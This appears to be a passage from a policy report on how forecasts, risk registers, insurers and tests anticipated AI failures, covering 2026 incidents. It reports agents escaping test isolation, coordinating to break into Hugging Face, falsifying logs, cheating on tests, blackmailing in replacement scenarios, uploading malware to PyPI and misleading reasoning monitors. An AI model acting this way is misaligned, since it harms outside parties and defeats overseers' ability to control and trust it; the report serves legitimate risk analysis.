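| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the programming test by 2030. AI had nearly reached that score four years early.

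Todd chose which forecasts to compare, including his own, so his article is not a neutral evaluation. But the misses are large, and he is frank about his own. He attributes them partly to AI having begun to improve faster in 2024. Many forecasters were unsure whether this would last, so they predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misjudged small gains in test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can mean that a large one will soon follow.

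Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Others overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

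The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported some of the panel's forecasts. It asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the average answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. The two can differ, because a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the others to call it rapid. Readers of the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected the post and its report.

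Experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between individuals, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. An official who consults only one well-qualified adviser may therefore get an answer far from the panel's median.

### The revisions of November 2026

In early November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice the historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to three times that rate would be unsurprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Within days, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

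The AI Futures Project's revision is the easiest to trace because the group had published its forecasts throughout the year. These forecasts cover several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

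| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts barely change |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The April change is in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at that point gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

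In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

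Events with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so a single surprise does not prove that the model was bad. METR's range was also wide, and a speed-up near the bottom of it would have been less surprising. But Lifland and colleagues treat the result as an error and are still looking for the cause. Like most other forecasters, they had again expected too little progress, although their own scenario had looked too fast a few months earlier.

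Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at almost everything, may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. Similarly, in the annual surveys, a widely discussed event changed opinion more than the evidence that had slowly accumulated before it.

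If Britain again leaves 18 months between editions of its risk register, the next edition will appear in January 2028. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI would probably have taken over much of AI research by then. The forecast can help planners decide how often to look for new risks, but it doesn't indicate how such a system would fail.

### A survey about a surprising experiment

Testing whether researchers can foresee new AI behaviour requires asking them about a result before they learn it. The best candidate for such a test is a survey connected with *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

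Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. When the researchers then asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers called the behaviour emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task had produced broad misbehaviour.

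Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later paper by a different team, reports that the respondents found the real results highly unexpected and calls this an "alarming gap" in understanding. The number of respondents, how the team chose them and the ratings they gave are unconfirmed, so nobody can calculate from this survey how often experts would fail such a test.

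The design has two strengths. The respondents did not know the outcome, so they couldn't adjust their memories to fit it the way Fischhoff's subjects did. Their task was also easier than a horizon scanner's, because the right answer was in the text they read. Experts who find a true result implausible when they read it are unlikely to put it on a list of their own.

Still, we can't judge experts' foresight in general from one result. Researchers are more likely to run such a survey when they think they have found something strange. If the respondents had rated 100 forthcoming results, they might have been right about most of them. Experts can also rate a result as surprising without thinking it impossible, and a careful expert could reasonably have given this one a probability of 5%.

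A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* disputes how strong the effect was, arguing that the most striking figures depend on hand-picked questions and that the cleanest tests, on a smaller model, gave much weaker results. If so, the experts were less wrong than they seemed. The commenter allows that even 5% might be surprising, because the questions had so little to do with code. Later work supports the basic finding. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the original researchers, describes a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1 and the same problem in models trained to reason step by step.

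The people who discovered the behaviour had not foreseen it either. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* quotes them as saying they found it by accident. A later version of the research, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, calls for a science of alignment that can predict when training will cause such behaviour.

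### Answering a question and thinking of it

Forecasters in a tournament answer questions that other people have written. For a new failure mode, writing the question is often harder than answering it. In 2024, few people would have thought to ask, "Will a model trained to write insecure code start recommending that AI enslave humans?" Once someone had asked, a researcher could have found the answer with a short training run and would have had little need for a forecast.

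The sensitivity of the whole exercise is *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of future failures that somebody asks about in advance and *r* is the share of those that the forecasters flag. If *q* is 30% and *r* is 71%, the same as the Birmingham centre's sensitivity, the exercise catches about 21% of failures. Perfect forecasters would raise this to only 30%, whereas asking the original forecasters about twice as many of the failures would raise it to about 43%.

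Tournaments measure only *r*. A failure that nobody asked about doesn't lower anyone's score, so forecasters can have an excellent record and still leave an organisation unprepared. The easiest questions to score also tend to be about things people already measure. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament's follow-up concerned how well models would perform on tests and in competitions. Someone who forecast all four perfectly would have known that models were about to become much more capable, but would have learned little about how they might misbehave.

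Better forecasts on known questions could still help a developer decide which possible failures to test first. Evidence that median forecasts are more accurate than individual ones suggests asking many people separately. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. A tournament for AI failures could also pay whoever first proposes a question that later proves important, even if their own forecast was wrong.

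## What registers and insurers said about AI before the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents in separate tests at OpenAI and a British government institute acted against outside companies and people in ways nobody had asked for. Insurers and governments had been publishing their views on AI for years, so we can compare what they wrote beforehand with what the agents did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

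OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. But some of the agents found one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

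Apart from the publication of the British register, the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal system, and the security team starts to repair it |
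| 8 July | With the system rebuilt and the old messages gone, agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 14 July | The British government publishes its new National Risk Register |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

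The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total.

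The agents were trying to pass the test. They could already work out any flag, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

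Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, they also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

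The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. Their work covered little outside the week of 7–13 July, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Commenters on the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. These limits matter most for claims about motives. OpenAI's own account confirms the break-in and the unauthorised messages.

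### The AI Security Institute's own incident

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents being tested at the AI Security Institute (AISI) also began to misbehave. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge, using seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the internet against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says several attempts came close to succeeding.

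Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of AISI's 43 runs with that model), and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of 35 runs). These figures are weak evidence about the difference between the models because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The behaviour went on for up to three days before general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI then contained it within about an hour.

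### Whether known precautions would have been enough

In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI told Parliament on 7 September that existing best practice in security, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents" (Narayan, 2026). If so, preventing them didn't require predicting how they would happen, because a developer that properly isolates its agents is protected against many kinds of misbehaviour, including some it hasn't thought of.

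AISI's case supports the minister. It already used much finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations, and could have used them in this one. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its security team closed one route that the agents had used and removed exposed passwords on about 5 July, but within days the agents found new ways onto the internet, partly through previously unknown flaws. Narayan also acknowledged that the organisations affected had met the cyber-security standards in their jurisdictions, so complying with those standards was not enough, although following best practice may well have been.

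Strict isolation also makes tests less realistic, and without internet access an agent can't download the tools it needs. AISI accepted the risk of allowing access because it did not expect agents to use the internet against people. So a description of the mechanism would still have been useful, because it could have persuaded AISI to take a precaution it already knew about.

### What insurers and officials had published

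Swiss Re's SONAR reports treated AI mainly as a source of losses that insurers might have to pay. In 2017 Swiss Re warned that reliance on shared cloud providers could cause many insured losses at once, and in 2018 that algorithms could be opaque, biased or misled. The 2024 edition compared AI with "silent cyber", the exposure that NotPetya had revealed. The 2025 edition was the latest when the incidents happened, and its closest emerging risk to AI was deepfakes and disinformation.

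In the foreword to the 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, ministers said in very general terms that technologies such as AI brought opportunities "but also a number of risks". The next edition, the *National Risk Register 2025*, came out in January 2025 and referred to AI as a chronic risk.

The Chronic Risks Analysis has a much fuller chapter on AI. The UK Government published it on 8 July 2025, exactly a year before the agents at OpenAI set up their second message board. Officials said that the chapter focused on frontier AI, and they listed "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges. But most of the detail is about biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud, and criminals or hostile states using AI for cyber attacks or to design biological weapons. The chapter doesn't discuss agents that act against their operators' wishes. It includes AISI's testing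 among the measures that reduce the risk, but doesn't mention that testing could itself cause an incident.

The most relevant official statement before the incidents was the parliamentary answer of 25 February 2026, in which Jarvis mentioned the loss-of-control scenarios in the science department's AI risk register but didn't describe them.

The UK government published its new National Risk Register on 14 July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face but two days before anyone disclosed it. The accompanying guide again treated AI as a chronic risk and said it could make cyber attacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch. When presenting the register, Darren Jones, a senior minister, said that AI offered "new ways for criminals" to attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

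The table below rates each text on the three levels set out at the start: category, mechanism and event. A text is correct about the category if it treats failures of AI systems themselves as a serious risk, and partly correct if it mentions AI only in general terms or as a tool for wrongdoers. It is correct about the mechanism if it describes agents pursuing a task by means their operators had not allowed, including attacks on outsiders and cooperation with other agents. To be correct about the event, it would have had to warn that agents would do this in a developer's or evaluator's own tests in about 2026.

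| Date | Text | Category | Mechanism | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SONAR on algorithms | Correct | Silent | Silent |
| 2023 | UK register | Partly correct | Silent | Silent |
| 2024 | SONAR on AI and silent cover | Correct | Silent | Silent |
| January 2025 | UK register | Partly correct | Silent | Silent |
| June 2025 | SONAR on deepfakes | Partly correct | Silent | Silent |
| July 2025 | Chronic Risks Analysis | Correct | Silent | Silent |
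| February 2026 | Parliamentary answer | Correct | Partly correct | Silent |
| 14 July 2026 | UK register and guide | Partly correct | Silent | Silent |

The two earlier SONAR texts identified the right category of risk because Swiss Re was concerned with AI that goes wrong as well as people who misuse it. But a biased algorithm gives a bad answer, while the agents in the 2026 incidents took a long series of actions. The article on silent cover was about which policy would pay, a point Swiss Re could make without knowing how an AI system would fail. The deepfakes topic only partly fits the category because the danger comes from the people who make the fakes.

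The 2023 register and its January 2025 successor get a lower mark for the category because their references to AI were too general. Almost any bad news about AI would have fit the foreword's "number of risks". Classifying AI as a chronic risk also pointed planners towards slow damage, but the attack on Hugging Face took a few days.

The mark for the Chronic Risks Analysis is the most debatable. Its phrase "outpacing safety measures" describes why a safeguard might fail but not what an AI system would then do, so it would apply equally well to a chatbot that gives out dangerous recipes. A lenient scorer might still call it partly correct about the mechanism, because it is close to how Narayan later explained the incidents. But readers who know what happened in July 2026 will see more in the phrase than anyone could have in July 2025.

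The parliamentary answer is partly correct about the mechanism because loss of control describes some of what happened. The agents acted against Hugging Face and OpenAI for about eight days without OpenAI's knowledge. But once OpenAI noticed them, it could start shutting them down, so people had not fully lost control.

The register of 14 July was therefore less specific about autonomous AI than a minister had been almost five months earlier. One of its new entries, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, would have helped planners prepare for some of the consequences. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers in that scenario break into data centres and steal data, and recovery takes days to weeks. But the scenario assumes a human attacker. When the attacker is an AI agent being tested, the most urgent task is to find the company running it, because that company may be able to stop the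 attack at once. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Scenarios in a register are meant to represent many possible events, so it is not a serious criticism that none of the sources mentioned this one. The comparison also covers only what the sources missed. Officials and insurers gave other warnings about AI, such as those on fraud and disinformation, and the events of July don't show that those were wrong.

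### What AI safety researchers had described

Researchers had known for years that an AI system may earn a high score in an unintended way, which they call reward hacking. OpenAI gives a well-known example from a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

By 2025 the cheating had become more deliberate. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated in METR's own tests. From the models' written reasoning, METR concluded that they knew the cheating went against what users wanted and did it anyway. On the scale used for the official texts, the report is correct about the category and partly correct about the mechanism, with a lead time of about a year. It does not address the event, because METR described cheating within a test and did not predict attacks on outsiders.

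The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large international group of experts published in February, scores the same. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists among the findings that people have less chance to intervene when agents work autonomously and that some models find loopholes in evaluations. But the experts judged that current systems, though improving, lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control. ASIS's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary for security professionals, calls loss of control a "hypothesized" risk.

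That judgement has held up, since the July agents did not achieve a full loss of control. But it could have reassured officials too much. Experts had described minor cheating, which was already common, and a catastrophic loss of control that was not yet possible. The July incidents fell between the two. British pandemic planners had left a similar gap between small and enormous outbreaks.

Some warnings came closer to the event. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported incidents in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat, and METR had recorded dozens more across the major AI companies. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that the way it trained models could lead to something like this. Nobody outside the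 company can tell how specific that warning was without seeing its text.

Experts who expected misbehaviour of this general kind were still surprised by the details. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong when she began to investigate, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. She had not expected so many agents or so many messages. She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers, as early news reports also suggested. She also had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying their records.

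This is a demanding test of foresight, and it went badly even though Cotra is a specialist and knew the outcome. The result suggests that a panel asked in 2025 to describe such an attack would have got much of the mechanism wrong. A LessWrong moderator made a similar point in the forum discussion, saying that people had predicted the behaviour "in the macro" but that the moderator had not predicted the details. A rough description would still have been useful, because a company that expects agents to cheat by any available means has reason to isolate them, even if it does not foresee a message board.

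The most precise warning came from inside OpenAI. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team there saw agents sending messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the system failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Only part of the company had the information, so a government department could hardly have put it in a register.

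### Why this knowledge did not reach the register

The register left out the category even though the British government knew about it. British officials helped to produce the International AI Safety Report, because AISI provides its secretariat. In March 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. In another answer that day, he listed autonomous AI capabilities among the subjects that AISI studied.

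Lawmakers did not find the subject too speculative either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, point out that a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already dealt with loss of control. Both were in place before the British register of July 2026. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wrote after the attack that no major American AI developer disputed that misaligned behaviour was a real and unsolved problem.

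A better explanation is that the knowledge didn't fit the register, which covers possible national emergencies whose likelihood someone can estimate. In early 2026 researchers could offer many cases of cheating that had done little damage, and a possible catastrophe that had no precedent. It was easier for officials to classify AI as a chronic risk. Once they had, the owners of acute risks had to consider how AI might make those risks worse, and the most obvious way was by helping human attackers.

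The government could also argue that the attack on Hugging Face would not have belonged in the register even if somebody had predicted it. Nobody died, essential services kept running, and the main victim was one American company. This is a good defence by the register's own standard, but a less convincing one if the attack was a near miss. Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to an AI takeover. That is a personal judgement with no agreed scale, and several readers questioned it, but a much milder view is enough to justify an entry. If 700 agents can break into a well-known technology company while trying to pass a test, officials can reasonably ask what would happen if agents broke into a hospital's suppliers or a water company.

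Officials also had limited information. These models were internal or ran with special settings, and IAPS notes that American companies have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents involving them. Officials abroad depended on what the companies chose to tell them. Some researchers had recognised that test environments needed attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dated July 2026, has separate sections on assessing loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations. But these are priorities for future research, and the paper may have come out too late to influence anyone's plans for that month.

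Insurers had less reason to look, since an agent that cheats in a developer's private test gives nobody a claim to make.

### What unpublished assessments may have contained

In its guide to the 2026 edition of the public register, the UK government says that it doesn't publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. The classified assessment or the science department's AI risk register could have described agents that break out of a test and attack another company. The marks in the table therefore apply only to what the public could read, and the government's own foresight may have been better.

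Two facts make it less likely that the government had a very detailed private warning. AISI, the part of government that knows most about frontier models, wrote that its own agents had acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It also left the agents' internet access open in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If another department had a precise scenario, it had apparently not persuaded AISI to change its tests.

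The government had also cited AISI's work as evidence that it could foresee such problems. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release and that this access had served to "identify risks in advance". The July incident partly supports this claim, because AISI discovered and published a new kind of behaviour. But AISI had set out to measure the models' skill at cyber attacks, and it learned about the new behaviour from a security alert.

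Secrecy also makes a correct warning less useful, because the businesses, charities and local planners the register is meant for can't prepare for a scenario they haven't seen. The good reasons for hiding how a hostile state might attack a power station apply less to a general description of agents exceeding their instructions, which AI companies and researchers were already publishing. If the government later releases its assessments from 2025 and 2026, as it released earlier ones for the Covid-19 Inquiry, outsiders could mark them in the same way.

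### Britain's response after the incidents

On 4 September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask for an update on the attack and the questions it raised (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In his statement three days later, Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. He also promised to consider whether cyber-security rules should cover autonomous systems more fully.

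The government announced broader measures on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Three of them relate directly to what happened in July.

- The government will explore whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, so that hospitals, utilities and other essential services have better protection from AI risks. It explicitly includes loss of control.
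- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre will work out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents.
- Officials will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident with agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle. The July attack supports the point about speed. The agents found working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and by 12 July had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. A response team that needed a week to assemble would have arrived after most of the damage.

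These measures address the mechanism much more directly than anything in the register three months earlier. But they are mostly plans to explore and consider options, and the government has left the details to later discussions with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but this commits the government to very little until it decides which legislation is necessary.

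Three months is still quick for British risk planning. After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, officials took two years to add an entry to the register. An official who proposes an entry on AI agents can now cite real incidents, with dates, numbers and a description of how the agents behaved. That evidence would not have been available in February 2026, when the member of Parliament asked for a loss-of-control scenario. It will be less help to anyone proposing an entry on a failure that has not yet happened.

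## What testing, incident reports and insurance claims reveal about AI failures

Horizon scanners, officials and forecasters mostly work from what other people have written, so someone who watches AI systems directly may see a new failure sooner. Developers and outside evaluators test models before release, companies and journalists report incidents, and insurers receive claims. A good test can reveal a failure before it harms anyone. An incident report usually follows the event by weeks or months, and a claim can follow it by years.

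### Failures that tests revealed first

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in simulated companies, where they had harmless business goals and could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. In these tests, the company either planned to replace the model with a newer version or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. When there was no other way to avoid replacement or reach the goal, models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, often despite direct orders not to.

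This description was precise enough for developers to test for the behaviour and train against it. A July 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests. It also describes four other failures in experiments, where agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy.

Testers have an advantage over horizon scanners because they don't have to think of a failure in advance. They only have to think of a situation and watch what the model does. But when researchers deliberately leave the model no honest way to succeed, the experiment gives little idea of how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

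On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and this behaviour soon mattered outside testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged cases of cheating in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

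Fifteen days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. On the scale used earlier for official texts, METR's result was correct about the category and partly correct about the mechanism, since it covered cheating and concealment but not attacks on outsiders. That lead time was short but sufficient to disconnect a test environment from the internet.

The cheating also undermined one signpost, the length of software task a model can complete. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable. If a developer had set a trigger at 100 hours, these estimates could not have shown whether the model had reached it.

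METR found the episode somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a finding from Apollo Research that weakens this reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down. In the second case, testers would have less reason to trust good behaviour in a test.

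### Failures that tests missed

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber-security tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. It needed an email address to register an account, so it looked for ways to pay for a phone number and then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the software. One of them leaked passwords, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

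Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cyber-security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within the permitted area. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. One or two runs before release would probably have revealed the problem, but nobody had thought of the exercise.

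Anthropic does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It had already described milder forms of the two main problems: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. In an earlier business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. The tests had therefore given Anthropic a fair idea of how such failures happen but a poor idea of how much damage they could do.

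Even with the full records, the company took time to work out what had gone wrong. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. An outside scorer classifying the incidents in August would probably have recorded a configuration error and missed the models' behaviour.

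All four incidents happened during testing, so a decision not to release the models would have come too late to prevent them. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is an inadequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before the public can use them. Monitoring can help manage the risk before release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape from a test, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

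Monitors can also miss failures. Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. In another exercise, which METR reported in October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

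### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs a test 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. Statisticians therefore treat 1% as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. The general version, known as the rule of three, puts the limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

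| Clean trials | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but a few hundred test runs without a failure are weak evidence about a model that people use millions of times a day.

Some real failures are so rare that a few hundred tests would probably miss them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that in the company's monitoring, Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. If the first rate were exactly 0.01%, a developer who ran 300 tests would have only a 3% chance of seeing the behaviour. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30,000 tests. At a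 rate of 0.0002%, the developer would need about 1.5 million.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often the weaker assumption. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cyber-security tests and found the first three of its incidents, which involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, yet Mythos 5 failed about 80% of the time in the exercise that recreated its incident. Both figures could be correct if the dangerous circumstances occurred together in only about one test in 20,000. A developer looking for unfamiliar failures is therefore likely to learn more from one run in each of 300 different situations than from 300 runs in the same one.

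A new model needs its own trials, because its predecessor's clean record is only indirect evidence of how it will behave. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, the rate of harmful actions fell from about 80% with Mythos 5 to about 30% with two later models, but it could as easily have risen.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and used its form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,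 but "did not rule out form submissions".

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic discovered the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date the company told the police.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
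| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring companies to report within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened it by only about a week. The police could not have raised the alarm either, because their system had marked the tip as spam.

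The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company groups them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. It describes the real-world effects as minimal. Most involved what it calls "persistence", where Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

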